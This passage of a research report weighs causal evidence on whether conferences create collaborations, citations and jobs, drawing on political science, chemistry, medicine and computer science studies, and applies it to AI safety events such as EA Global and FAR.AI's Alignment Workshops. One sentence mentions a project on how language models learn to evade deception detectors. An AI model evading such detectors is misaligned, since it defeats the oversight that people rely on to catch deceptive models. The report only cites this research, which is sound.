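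Pairs from different subfields of chemistry gained 95 percent, compared with 40 percent for pairs from the same subfield. Catalini and colleagues report that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), as is the difference between the most and least productive pairs (p = 0.003). But the standard errors in the same table suggest p-values of about 0.16 and 0.11 if the groups are independent. The advantage of complementary partners is therefore less certain than the overall effect.

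Pairs that included a woman did not respond to cheaper flights, although only a tenth of the chemists in the sample were women. The economists suggest that women may have had less freedom to travel.

Some of the new work displaced other work. When both chemists in a pair were more productive than their colleagues, their joint papers with less productive local colleagues fell by about half. The less productive chemists wrote more with each other, and the total number of local collaborations rose slightly. This is stronger evidence of displacement than Campos and colleagues could obtain from the cancelled political science meeting. It also suggests that people who lose a collaborator to someone far away may find another nearby.

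### Repeated visits and existing partners

The flights study is good evidence that meeting in person matters, but it doesn't isolate the value of a first meeting. Catalini and colleagues did not observe why people flew. A chemist could have used a cheaper ticket to attend a conference, or to visit an existing collaborator's laboratory to use an instrument or settle a disagreement over a draft. In their theoretical model, they assume that scientists already know their possible partners and only need to decide whether working with one of them is worth the travel.

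The timing also suggests that existing projects benefited. Joint papers rose by about 62 percent in the calendar year Southwest began flying. Chemistry journals typically took three to ten months to publish a submitted paper, so few pairs could have met, done the research and published it that quickly. If the flights caused this early increase, they probably did so mainly by helping people finish work they had already begun.

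The effect was also stronger for the 9 percent of pairs who published together both before and after the route opened than for those who did so only before or only after. Catalini and colleagues did find signs of new collaborations, but two people who publish their first joint paper may have known each other for years.

Chemists often need each other's equipment, which they can't share over a video call. But equipment can't fully explain the effect, because cheaper flights also raised joint papers among mathematicians by about 28 percent. The study period ended in 2012, when most distant partners relied on email and telephone. Better video calls may since have replaced some visits, so the effect of cheaper flights could be smaller today.

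### Trust and tacit knowledge

Sociologists of science have a broader argument for meeting in person. *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* (Collins, Leonard-Clarke and Mason-Wilkes, 2023) contrasts two views of scientific communication. If scientists only exchange information, they can do it online with little loss. But they may need to spend time together if they also learn how people in their field think, whom to believe and which claims their colleagues no longer take seriously, much as someone learns a language by living among its speakers.

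Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down. One physicist said that you learn which results people believe by mentioning a paper at lunch and watching how everyone reacts. Another said that he and the previous speaker at a conference presented contradictory measurements, argued for two days and then checked their experiments. They agreed within a couple of months, and he thought that without the meeting the dispute might have continued in journals for years.

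Collins and colleagues surveyed physicists working on gravitational waves and on photonics, the science of light, in April 2020 and again that November. In the first survey, the physicists reported an average of about 1.25 useful new relationships each per year from conferences. At that rate, the 56 people who answered the second survey would have formed about 35 during six months of lockdown. They reported six in total, and 53 of them reported none.

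The drop is striking, but the two figures measure different things. The first comes from people's memories of useful encounters at conferences, while the second comes from a question about lasting or working relationships, which people may not recognise within six months. Lockdown also stopped laboratory visits and job moves. Some of the physicists had little chance to talk to a stranger online, because they described meetings with existing teams or with too many people to see who was there. At the virtual Scialogs, strangers did form teams online when organisers put them in small groups and gave them a reason to work together.

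Collins and colleagues would reply that writing a proposal together requires much less trust than relying on someone's measurements for ten years. They expect the damage to appear slowly, because established scientists can draw on friendships they formed in person, so it may take a generation to find out. The concern is reasonable, but the delay makes the theory hard to test. One of their own respondents also complicated the theory, saying that newcomers to a large gravitational-wave project absorb its culture through online meetings and emails too, though more slowly than in person.

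The best early evidence on meeting online comes from early-career researchers, since they have no old friendships to rely on. About a third of the answers to the two open questions in November mentioned harm to newcomers. One postdoctoral researcher had to depend on a supervisor's contacts, and a postgraduate researcher thought remote meetings were fine for established researchers but much worse for those still building a network. These are impressions from small samples, but they match Zajdela's finding that people got to know fewer others online.

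Collins and colleagues would reserve long flights for meetings that leave plenty of time for personal contact, and they think busy speakers who fly in for one talk should give it remotely. They also expect routine research, where everyone already accepts the methods, to need less face-to-face contact than new and disputed work.

### Cost, access and emissions

The main argument for online meetings is that they include people who can't attend in person. Sarabipour (2020) argues in *Virtual conferences raise standards for accessibility and interactions* that virtual conferences are cheaper, take less time and include more people, especially early-career researchers and those far from the usual venues. Visas, disability and caring for children can also keep people away, even when travel is cheap.

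For researchers who could never have travelled, a funder should compare an online conference with no conference at all. If an online meeting gives each participant half as many new acquaintances as an in-person one but twice as many people take part, the total number of new acquaintances is the same, and more of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been left out.

The environmental argument is stronger still. According to *The Need for Sustainability, Equity, and International Exchange*, virtual conferences can reduce emissions by up to 94 percent, and hybrid conferences (partly online, partly in person) by 60 to 70 percent. That reduction might justify a small loss of collaboration, but nobody has measured the loss well enough to calculate how many fewer collaborations form for each tonne of emissions avoided.

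Scientists see advantages in both formats. In a poll by the journal *Nature*, 74 percent of respondents wanted meetings to stay virtual or keep some virtual parts after the pandemic, and 69 percent named the lack of in-person networking as a drawback of virtual ones (Associations Now, *New Poll Reveals Pros and Cons of Virtual and In-Person Meetings*, 2021). *Virtual student-led neuroscience conferencing* reports that 65 percent of delegates to an online neuroscience conference for students preferred the online format afterward, though people who disliked online conferences were probably less likely to attend.

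### The return to in-person and hybrid meetings

Most organisers went back to meeting in person once they could. *Reverse adoption of information and communication technology among organisers of academic conferences* covers 547 calls for papers for conferences between August 2022 and July 2023. Two thirds were for in-person conferences, a fifth for hybrid ones and 13 percent for virtual ones. This is evidence of what organisers prefer, but their reasons may be unrelated to collaboration. For example, registration fees help pay for scientific societies, and many people enjoy the trip.

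Some researchers have objected to this return, especially in environmental science. *The reversion to in-person conferences* (2025) proposes alternating between formats, moving some activities online and linking several local meetings. RCSA decided to keep Scialog in person rather than offer full hybrid meetings because it would be hard to keep everyone on an equal footing. Even so, two fellows who had to isolate with COVID during in-person conferences took part remotely, found partners and wrote successful proposals.

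*Catalyzing collaboration through intentional design* (Bennett and Xiao, 2026) describes a more ambitious hybrid meeting on computer models of patients' bodies. Over 200 people took part, and more than ten interdisciplinary teams formed, at least one of which kept working together. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of those teams would have formed anyway or whether attending remotely made people less likely to join one.

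*Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests* (Physics World, 2025) reports that academics who switched to hybrid work and remote collaboration widened their networks but did less influential research. Yet Catalini and colleagues found that chemists' papers with distant partners received 6 to 7 percent more citations than the same chemists' papers with local ones. Neither comparison tests conferences, and the chemists could visit their distant partners. Perhaps people work well at a distance if they sometimes meet, but do worse if they rarely see anyone in person.

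Local meetings linked online are meant to provide some personal contact without long flights. *MEEhubs2024* describes a microbial ecology conference that tried this, with participants gathering at regional hubs or joining from home. Those who joined from home reported fewer scientific discussions than those at the hubs, and some felt like second-class participants. People at the hubs enjoyed meeting face to face, but some already knew many of the others there, which limited their chances of making new contacts. A hub saves the most travel when it gathers people who live near each other, but the collaborations lost when the political science meeting was cancelled were mostly between people at different institutions.

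## Career opportunity as citations, mentoring and jobs

A conference can help a researcher's career even if she doesn't find a coauthor there. A stranger may read her paper after hearing her talk, a discussant may catch a mistake, or a professor may remember her when a job opens up. Researchers usually measure these benefits by attention to a person's work (downloads and citations), publications and grants, and jobs, from a first post to tenure.

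A citation is fairly easy to connect to a conference because it refers to one paper, presented on a particular day. A job offer is harder to connect because it depends on years of work, references, the other candidates and the number of posts. The causal evidence on conferences is therefore most direct for attention to papers, which is also the outcome furthest from a job. A randomised trial of a mentoring workshop gives some indirect evidence on publications and grants. The cancelled political science meeting provides a rough test for jobs, because the association also called off its job interviews.

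### Citations of papers that nobody heard

The cancellation of the 2012 APSA meeting left about 3,000 political science papers without a conference audience. De Leon and McQuillin compared them with papers from earlier APSA meetings and from the Midwest meetings, 29,142 papers in all. They counted each paper's downloads from an online repository. They also collected Google Scholar citations for 15,144 papers, which included all the APSA papers and a random sample of the Midwest ones.

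Four years after the planned meeting, 14.5 percent of the papers on the cancelled programme had been cited at least once. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the figure would have been 5.7 percentage points, or about 39 percent, higher if the meeting had taken place. The confidence interval runs from almost zero to 11 points. By this estimate, the cancellation left roughly 170 papers uncited that would otherwise have been cited. The estimated effect on the chance of five or more citations is smaller and not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that the meeting would have made obscure papers influential.

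The cancellation also reduced downloads by about five per paper, compared with an average of nine. This result is statistically firmer, but the comparison behind it is weak. APSA encourages authors to upload their papers, and about a fifth of the APSA papers were in the repository, but fewer than 3 percent of the Midwest papers were. The Midwest papers are therefore a poor guide to how APSA downloads would have changed without the storm.

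The citation estimate has a less obvious weakness. De Leon and McQuillin checked the papers from all four years at the same time, so papers from 2009 had three more years to attract citations than papers from 2012. Their equation, slightly simplified, deals with this as follows:

Cᵢₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + λ·(APSAₛ × t) + β·(APSAₛ × 2012ₜ) + κ·Xᵢₛₜ + εᵢₛₜ

C is 1 if paper i has a citation and 0 otherwise. α is the usual level for each series of meetings, and γ captures what papers from the same year have in common, including their age. X describes the authors. λ lets the gap between the two series change by the same amount every year. β is how far the cancelled meeting departs from that trend.

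But papers often gain their first citations quickly and then more slowly, so the gap may follow a curve. In this invented example, no meeting is cancelled, and APSA papers are always twice as likely to have a citation as Midwest papers of the same age.

| Share of papers with a citation | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APSA | 24% | 22% | 18% | 12% |
| Midwest | 12% | 11% | 9% | 6% |
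| Gap in points | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

A straight line through the first three gaps predicts a gap of 7.7 points in 2012. The true gap is 6, so the method would show a loss of 1.7 points even without a cancellation. If this error explained most of the real result, we would expect the estimate to shrink as the papers aged and the curve flattened. Instead, the estimate rose from 3.3 points after two years to 5.7 after four, although the later search was also more thorough.

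The trend also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, because extending a line from three earlier years magnifies any unusual result in those years. If each meeting has an independent shock of one percentage point, as in the rough calculation for collaborations, the standard error rises from 2.8 to about 3.8 points, and the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero.

De Leon and McQuillin probably understate the benefit of the meetings in one respect. They counted a paper only if they found it with the same authors and a similar title, so they would miss a paper whose authors retitled it, split it or added a coauthor after getting useful comments. This would lower their estimate if the meetings that took place led to more of these changes.

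### Maturation and advertisement

De Leon and McQuillin describe two ways that presenting a paper could bring it citations. One is "maturation", where authors improve a paper, or finish one they would have abandoned, because they present it and hear comments. The other is "advertisement", where people learn about a paper they would otherwise have missed, or remember it better.

The cancellation removed only part of what the meeting would have provided. Most authors had presumably prepared their talks by the time APSA cancelled it, so they had already done some of the work that a deadline forces. APSA also mailed printed programmes to the participants, who could still look up each other's papers.

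There is some direct evidence of maturation. Two years after the cancelled meeting, its papers were about 6 percentage points less likely than expected to appear on Google Scholar. This is a large drop, since only 27 percent of all the papers appeared there. Authors can't attract citations for drafts they never release.

De Leon and McQuillin looked for advertisement by checking who had cited each paper. Advertisement should bring citations mainly from people who were at the meeting, while maturation, which makes the paper itself better, should bring them from everyone. In the version of the analysis with a baseline for each author, the cancellation lowered the chance of a citation from a fellow participant by 5.3 percentage points and from an outsider by 7.6 points. Each drop is a little under half of the average for that group, which fits maturation.

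The chance of a citation from someone in the same session fell by 2.4 points. A drop that large hints at advertisement among the people in the room, but it exceeds the average chance of 2.1 percent, which shows how imprecise the estimate is. The test also can't fully separate the two explanations, because people who hear a good talk may tell colleagues who weren't there.

De Leon and McQuillin conclude that less prominent authors gained the most from the meeting, mainly through maturation, and that prominent authors gained through advertisement. The table gives the estimated effects of the cancellation in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Asterisks mark significance at the 5 percent level.

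| Authors' record before the meeting | Any citation | Citation from the same session |
|---|---|---|
| No publications | −6.5 (3.4) | +0.8 (0.8) |
| One or two publications | −6.1 (7.0) | −0.3 (1.7) |
| More than two publications | −5.4 (6.9) | −6.0* (2.4) |
| No citations of earlier publications | −7.1* (3.2) | +0.2 (0.8) |
| At least one such citation | −4.3 (6.0) | −4.0* (1.9) |

In the first column, the estimated losses are similar for authors with no publications and authors with several. The estimates for newcomers are closer to statistical significance because they are more precise, so the column does not show that newcomers gained more.

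In the second column, authors with more than two publications lost citations from people in their session, while authors with none did not, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. De Leon and McQuillin can't tell whether experienced authors brought better papers or the audience paid more attention to names it already knew. Neither explanation is encouraging for a first-time presenter hoping to be noticed. For authors without publications, the data rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point in the chance of a citation from someone in the same session. If presenting helped them, it was probably by getting them to finish the paper.

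Affiliation may matter more than experience. Papers from outside the top 100 departments lost 8.9 points from the cancellation, while papers from the top ten appeared to gain 12.4 points, although that gain is not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups would be just statistically significant on its own, but it is one of many that de Leon and McQuillin examined. They suggest that some citations may have moved from one group to the other. For example, a political scientist who did not hear an unknown speaker might have cited a famous one instead. The meeting could then bring citations to people from lesser-known departments without changing the total.

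Papers also seemed to lose the most if their session included highly cited academics both as presenters and as chair or discussant. The loss was 15 points, compared with 9 points in sessions with no such academics in these roles. A young researcher might reasonably want a well-known discussant, but most of the differences between session types are not statistically significant. Organisers may also put the most promising papers in sessions with highly cited academics.

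### Talks that clash

Most of the political science papers were drafts that few people could have seen before the meeting. Reading a paper online might be a good substitute for hearing about it if the paper is finished and easy to find. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested this at 25 computer science conferences, using timetable clashes.

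Attendees used an app called Confer to browse the papers and "Like" the ones that interested them, and the app gave them a personal schedule. An attendee couldn't hear two Liked papers presented at the same time, but could still read both online. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared papers with and without such clashes, using a separate baseline for each attendee and each paper, so famous papers and attendees who cite many papers do not distort the result. The data include 2,481 attendees, 5,996 papers and 83,726 Likes.

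Being able to hear a talk on a Liked paper raised an attendee's chance of citing the paper within two years from 2.4 to 3.9 percent, a relative increase of 62.5 percent. If 40 people want to hear a talk and all of them have a scheduling clash, removing the clashes would raise the expected number who cite the paper within two years from about 1 to about 1.6. A well-timed talk is useful to the speaker, but the extra citations are unlikely to transform her career.

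People who come for one talk usually stay for the others in the session. When attendees had Liked one paper in a session, being able to attend raised the chance that they would cite another paper there that they had not Liked, from about 0.4 to 0.9 percent. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that these chance discoveries make up 30.5 percent of the citations that the talks produced. A lesser-known speaker may therefore benefit from sharing a session with a popular one.

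Maturation can't explain these results, because the papers were already final. The talks must have made people more aware of the papers or more likely to engage with them. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that a scheduled talk works partly as a commitment, because people often never read the papers they save for later but have little choice except to listen once they are in the room.

The effect was concentrated among papers close to the attendee's earlier work and was indistinguishable from zero for distant papers. This resembles the short-run result at Harvard, where sharing a room led to more joint applications only among researchers in the same clinical area. If the same holds elsewhere, a talk mostly makes a researcher better known to people who already work on similar problems, and helps less with entering a new field.

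The method assumes that clashes are as good as random after adjusting for each attendee's and each paper's baseline citation rate. This could fail if organisers avoid scheduling similar topics against each other. Papers on an attendee's favourite topic would then clash with few of her other Likes, while a paper on a side interest might clash with several papers on her favourite topic. She would be more likely to cite the papers without clashes even if she saw none of the talks. The baselines would not remove this bias, because it depends on how well each paper matches the particular attendee's interests.

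In another respect the estimate is too low, because Teplitskiy and colleagues know which talks people could attend but not which ones they did. Hearing a talk must have a larger effect than being free to hear it. Their study also complements the one on the cancelled meeting, which can't separate the effect of the talks from that of the dinners because the cancellation removed both.

### Meetings, ties and mathematicians

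*Comments are welcome* (Minondo, 2020) summarises Keith Head and coauthors' analysis of the Joint Mathematics Meetings between 1990 and 2009. A mathematician was more likely to cite another if both had been at the same meeting, and more likely still if both had been in the session where the cited paper was presented.

People who choose the same session usually work on similar problems, so we would expect them to cite each other more even if they had never met. *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows* (Head, Li and Minondo, 2019) examined whether mathematicians are more likely to cite people they have written with, worked alongside or know through a doctoral adviser. The estimated effect of these ties was much too large without an adjustment for the papers' subjects. With the strictest adjustment, one tie still raised the odds of a citation by 46 percent on average.

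The pattern of these citations suggests that ties spread information. Mathematicians had about seven times the normal odds of citing a paper by their own adviser, and a smaller increase in the odds of citing one by a former student. Ties mattered more for papers that were recent or had few citations, which are harder to find by other means. After accounting for ties, the influence of distance had faded by 2004, while the influence of ties had not weakened.

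If a conference creates a lasting tie, citations may therefore follow for years. But the ties in this study come from doctoral training, shared workplaces and joint papers. A single conversation at a conference is a much weaker connection, so the 46 percent figure does not estimate the effect of one meeting.

Minondo cites work by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger on the exclusion of scientists from Germany and its allies from international meetings during and after the First World War, as do De Leon and McQuillin. Citations between the two sides fell, but foreign journals also arrived late in those years, so exclusion from meetings was not the only cause.

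### Comments, seminars and better journals

Citations help a career partly because they suggest that other people value the work. Hiring and promotion committees also look at where a researcher publishes, and a conference could help her publish in a better venue by improving the paper before she submits it.

Minondo examined this for young economists by following 5,118 projects by 2,067 doctoral candidates from leading American departments. By the end of 2019, 806 of the projects had appeared in journals. He used each paper's acknowledgments to count how many people had commented on it and at how many seminars and conferences it had been presented. A strong paper might attract both invitations and a good journal, so he also recorded whether it was the candidate's "job market paper", the one shown to employers. Candidates normally choose their best project for this, so the choice is a rough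 measure of initial quality.

After Minondo adjusted for individual comments, seminars, the author's quality and the choice of job market paper, presenting at one conference instead of none was associated with a journal score about 2 percent lower, with a confidence interval from roughly minus 10 to plus 7 percent. In his simplest comparison, which considered conferences alone, the score was about 26 percent higher. Seminars and individual comments still predicted better journals after the adjustment.

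Minondo's result shows only that conferences had no visible benefit beyond the comments and seminars. Conferences may still have helped by leading to some of those comments. For example, an economist may present her paper at a conference and meet someone whose comments help get it into a better journal. The conference deserves some of the credit, but Minondo's adjustment attributes all of it to the comments.

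The result for seminars is also hard to interpret as causal. Universities ask candidates they are considering to present their job market papers, and some of the seminars thanked in the papers are probably these job talks. Candidates whose papers were already good would then impress employers and give more seminars. The study also includes only published papers, so it can't detect whether seminars help projects that would otherwise have failed, as maturation seems to have done for the political scientists.

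The cancellation caused no detectable fall in the political scientists' later publications. De Leon and McQuillin say this holds after adjusting for quality, but they give no figure.

### A randomised mentoring workshop

A more intensive event may have a larger effect on publications. CeMENT is a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors in economics, who usually don't have tenure yet. Francine Blau, Janet Currie, Rachel Croson and Donna Ginther evaluated it in a randomised trial and published interim results in 2010. According to de Leon and McQuillin, the trial showed effects on participants' later publications and research grant applications.

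Random assignment makes this strong evidence of the workshop's effect. The women who were not given a place could still go to ordinary conferences, and almost certainly went to some, so the trial measures what the workshop added to a normal academic life.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to conferences. Campos, de Leon and McQuillin call the workshop "arguably similar to a small conference". But de Leon and McQuillin point out elsewhere that Blau and her coauthors suggested applying the result to other mentoring programmes, not to conferences.

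The second view is more convincing. A mentoring workshop brings together people at the same career stage to help them with the tenure decision they all face. A small group of peers may also discuss a participant's working paper. At a large open conference, a young researcher may get two questions after her talk and spend the evening with people she already knows. To find a mentor there, she probably has to approach one herself, which is easiest for people who are already confident or well connected.

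The women in the trial also wanted this kind of help, so the lottery measures the effect on people like them. The effect could be much smaller for someone who only wants to present her paper. The workshop combines advice, feedback and a new group of peers. Even if it greatly improves careers, a conference organiser who copies one of these parts can't assume that it was the part that worked.

### Job interviews after the cancellation

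Employers can usually interview candidates for academic posts at the APSA meeting. These interviews help departments decide whom to invite to campus, mostly for jobs that begin the following autumn. If employers and candidates depend on the meeting to find each other, fewer candidates should have found jobs after the cancellation.

Campos and colleagues report, using the association's figures, that exactly the same share of candidates secured academic posts in the 2012/13 job market as in 2011/12 and 2013/14. Slightly fewer candidates got faculty positions, but a rise in postdoctoral positions offset the drop.

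That small shift might matter to the candidates. A postdoctoral position is usually temporary, so a candidate who gets one instead of a faculty job counts as placed but has to search again soon. Departments may have been more reluctant to commit to a long appointment without the first meeting. But these shares vary a little from year to year, so the storm may not have caused the shift.

Employers could also replace the interviews. Higher Ed Dive reported that many were called off or postponed, but that department chairs regarded them as an early stage that they could easily reschedule by Skype or telephone. David Primo, director of graduate studies in political science at the University of Rochester, said many research universities did not use such interviews. He expected technology and costs to make them obsolete.

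The cancellation therefore lets us compare interviews in a conference hotel with interviews by other means, and the result suggests that the hotel interviews were not essential. It is weaker evidence about the informal side of the meeting, because a department can reschedule an interview with someone on its list but not a chance introduction to someone else. Higher Ed Dive quotes an article describing the interviews and informal introductions as some candidates' best chance to impress many recruiters.

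### Who gets a fixed number of jobs

Even if those introductions matter a great deal, they may not change the share of candidates with jobs. University departments decide how many people to hire largely based on budgets and retirements, so a meeting can change who gets the jobs without changing how many there are.

Suppose 100 candidates compete for 60 jobs. At a meeting, ten candidates from little-known departments impress employers who would otherwise have ignored their applications, and they get jobs that would have gone to ten others. The meeting changes the outcome for 20 people, but 60% of the candidates get a job either way, so someone looking only at the overall share would conclude that the meeting had no effect.

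This is displacement again, and it is likely to be stronger for jobs than for collaborations, because two people can't hold the same lectureship, but two researchers who start a project don't prevent two others from starting one. A conference may get a candidate a job without creating any additional jobs. That may be enough for a funder who wants to help particular people. A funder who wants more people working in a field needs evidence that the conference helped fill posts that would have stayed empty, persuaded someone to create a post, or kept people who would have left.

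The quality of matches between candidates and departments can also change while the number of jobs stays fixed. If a department learns more about a candidate in person than by telephone, it may hire someone who suits it better and who may publish more and stay longer. Campos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that candidates who were due to present at the meeting may have done worse while others did better.

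Campos and colleagues looked for indirect signs that the cancellation had led more people to leave academia or join departments that did not suit them. Either should have reduced how much the participants published, but they detected no such fall. They also checked whether participants with no publications at the time of the meeting, most of whom were probably early in their careers, published anything later. The effects of the cancellation were weak and inconsistent in direction.

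These checks could easily miss a real effect on job candidates. Suppose one in ten people on the programme was a candidate, and a worse match reduced each candidate's output by a tenth of an article over the two years the researchers counted. The average for everyone on the programme would fall by 0.01 articles, which is half the standard error of the estimate. A better study would follow the candidates and record where each was hired, whether they had planned to interview at the meeting, and whether they were still in the post several years later.

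## What the findings imply for AI safety conferences

The causal evidence comes from political science, medicine, chemistry and other established fields, so how far it supports AI safety conferences depends on how closely they resemble the meetings studied. Political science departments could reschedule their cancelled 2012 interviews because they already knew which candidates they wanted to see. Employers may not know of someone trying to move into AI safety, and organisers present their conferences as a way to meet employers, funders and collaborators.

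### EA Global, the Alignment Workshops and IASEAI

EA Global is a series of conferences for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good. Attendees work on AI safety, global health, animal welfare and other causes. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, the conferences last two or three days and attract from several hundred to more than a thousand people. Staff admit the applicants who seem most able to help each other. Attendees then use an app to find people, book one-to-one meetings and look at a jobs board. *EA Global 2026 applications now open* lists the organisers' aims for 2026 as coordination on global problems, career growth and collaboration. The London conference in June 2025 was the largest up to then, with 1,596 people (*A reflection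 on EA Global London*, 2025).

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, runs smaller and more technical Alignment Workshops, which last one or two days. Over 300 researchers attended the San Diego workshop in December 2025 (FAR.AI Staff (2025), *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*). More than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts came to London in March 2026 (*London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)), and nearly 200 people to Seoul in July (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026)). FAR.AI wants attendees to better understand the risks from artificial general intelligence and explore together how to reduce them (*London Alignment Workshop*). Its *Events* page also mentions collaboration and "lasting connections". People can express interest, but only those FAR.AI invites can attend (*FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*).

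The conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is closer to an ordinary academic meeting. The association grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (CDAC Network, an IASEAI affiliate). Its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, was free and by invitation, and was intended for experts from academia, civil society, industry, media and government to discuss the latest work on AI safety and ethics (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second, in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). The association publishes papers in the *Proceedings of IASEAI Conference* (2026). The German research centre DFKI helped run a workshop at the 2026 conference to strengthen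 collaboration between disciplines (DFKI's *IASEAI’2026 conference* (2026)).

None of these events closely matches a meeting whose effects have been studied causally. The Alignment Workshops are closest in size to the Gordon Research Conferences, but people at a Gordon conference spend a week together. Like the cancelled political science meeting, EA Global covers a wide range of subjects, but it has fewer than half as many people.

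### The argument from other fields

To conclude from the existing studies that an AI safety conference is worth holding for the collaborations and careers it creates, we need five premises:

1. Meetings make it easier to find a suitable partner, employee or employer.
2. People in AI safety have trouble finding each other without them.
3. Those who meet at the event would not have met anyway.
4. Meeting leads to useful work or to a hire.
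5. The gain is worth more than the work it displaces and the cost of the event.

A conference could easily introduce hundreds of people and still be a poor use of money if most of them would have met within a few months anyway.

### Search costs among newcomers and specialists

The Harvard lottery is the cleanest evidence that a meeting can make collaborators easier to find, and the results from Scialog's mini groups also support this. In both cases, organisers decided who would meet, whereas EA Global attendees mostly decide for themselves, using profiles that can include people's work, the topics they want to discuss and the expertise they can offer. Attendees know what they need, so they may choose well. But they may also book people they could have emailed anyway, or compete for the same few well-known researchers, in which case a meeting could have a much smaller effect than at Scialog.

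The profiles also contain some of the information that people would otherwise have to learn through conversation, and organisers can provide profiles without hiring a venue. The Centre for Effective Altruism already runs EA Connect, a three-day virtual conference with a career fair, where attendees book one-to-one meetings through the same app. Part of how EA Global helps people find each other is therefore available online, although the virtual Scialogs suggest that people get to know fewer others online.

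The right collaborators are probably hard to find in AI safety. Political scientists share departments, journals, an annual meeting and a job market, while people in AI safety work for companies, government institutes, universities and small charities, and their training may have little in common. Speakers at the London workshop discussed game theory, biological risks, the European Union's AI Act and the inner workings of language models. An official who needs help testing a model may not know whom to ask or how to judge the answer. Newcomers know even fewer people. At the Gordon conferences, junior attendees formed more collaborations with fellow participants than senior ones did, although their networks may have been growing anyway.

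On the other hand, much of the field works in a few places. FAR.AI lists 34 speakers for the London workshop, 12 of whom worked for Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. Both have their main offices in London, so many of these people could meet without a conference. Specialists on a narrow topic may also know each other already. For example, speakers from Google DeepMind and FAR.AI presented the same project, on how models learn to evade deception detectors, at the London and Seoul workshops.

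People also discuss AI safety online, including on the EA Forum, which covers other causes too. In 2025, about 11,400 people logged in to the forum, and about 1,800 of them read at least 20 posts and wrote something themselves (Li 2026, *CEA is growing again*). Someone who reads a researcher's posts and comments for a year may learn more about how she thinks than they would from half an hour with her at a conference.

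Meetings can still be useful where researchers already have hubs and forums. At Harvard, sharing a room seems to have helped even people who worked close together and had a searchable directory. A forum is also less useful than a meeting for finding out whether someone has time for a new project, or for hearing opinions of a colleague's work that they would not write in public.

Search costs are probably highest for newcomers who live far from a hub, and selective events can leave these people out. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026), a researcher who entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge writes that the bar for attending the London workshop was higher than expected. EA Global is mainly for people who already understand effective altruism well and act on it, though the related EAGx conferences, run by local organisers, accept a broader audience. The people an event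 could help most may therefore be the least likely to get in. However, an event full of newcomers gives each of them fewer experienced people to meet.

### People who would have met anyway

Campos and colleagues found that joint work fell after a storm cancelled the political science meeting. This is the most relevant evidence that some matches depend on an event, although it is uncertain because they studied only one storm. Email, department seminars and other conferences apparently did not fully replace the meeting.

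In AI safety, a missed meeting may more often delay a match than prevent it. At least five people spoke at both the San Diego workshop and the London one three months later. FAR.AI held the San Diego and Seoul workshops next to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, so many attendees would presumably have been in the same city that week anyway. This makes the workshops cheaper to attend, because those attendees had already paid for the flight, but it also means that fewer introductions depend on the workshops.

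IASEAI's conference may do better in this respect because its attendees come from 65 countries and several professions, and so have fewer other occasions to meet. The cancellation of the political science meeting mainly reduced collaborations between people at different institutions. But distance makes it harder to continue a project after the conference. When flights became cheaper, chemists who lived far apart wrote more papers together, which suggests that a single meeting is often not enough.

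Selection makes it especially hard to judge the effects of events that admit people for their commitment. The Centre for Effective Altruism counts EA Global attendees among people who are starting to take substantial action, but Li explains that this is because of the admissions bar, and that attending is not itself a commitment. The centre also encourages the local groups it mentors to send committed members to its conferences. If many attendees later work on AI safety, that is roughly what we would expect from how they were selected.

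Career changes among participants can far outnumber those a programme causes, as one course for newcomers suggests. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates were working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began. BlueDot estimates that only 20 of the additional 105 would not have been doing so without the course. This is the organiser's own estimate, based on graduates' survey answers and earlier career plans, so it could be too high or too low. The ratio could also be quite different for a weekend conference. But if BlueDot credits its course with only about a fifth of the career changes among its graduates, conference organisers should not assume that they caused most of the hires among their attendees.

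BlueDot also believes that it helped the other 85 find good opportunities sooner or perform better in their jobs. Speeding up a career change by a year is valuable, and conferences may do this more often than they change someone's career entirely. Studies of whether people ever collaborated would miss most of this benefit, because they count a match the same whether it happens now or a year later.

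### From an introduction to useful work

The evidence that introductions lead to published work is mixed. Cancelling the political science meeting seems to have reduced joint publications among its would-be participants, but sharing a room at Harvard had no detectable average effect on joint papers. Nobody seems to have published results on joint publications for Scialog. Assuming that most new contacts at an AI safety event turn into projects would be a mistake.

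People at these events usually report whom they met but not what came of it. Eight members of MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics and risks of AI, went to EA Global in London in May 2026. They met people from the funder Longview Philanthropy, the research organisation Epoch and the UK AI institute, and found a lot of interest in their work (MIT FutureTech (2026)). Such a group would want these contacts, but they could lead to a grant, a joint paper or nothing. Wache reports that in a survey four months after an AI safety retreat, seven of 36 respondents said they had started research collaborations with people they met there. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have started collaborations without the retreat.

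Hires are even harder to predict from evidence in other fields. The share of political science candidates who found academic posts did not fall after the cancellation. If AI safety works the same way, a career fair changes who gets hired but doesn't increase the number of hires.

AI safety may be different for two reasons. First, a university department's budget determines how many lecturers it hires, while a new AI safety organisation may leave a post empty until it finds the right person, or create one for somebody it wants. BlueDot writes that the field now has far more opportunities than it had for BlueDot's 2022 graduates. Second, a small organisation may lack the reputation that brings a well-known department hundreds of applications, so meeting people could matter more to it.

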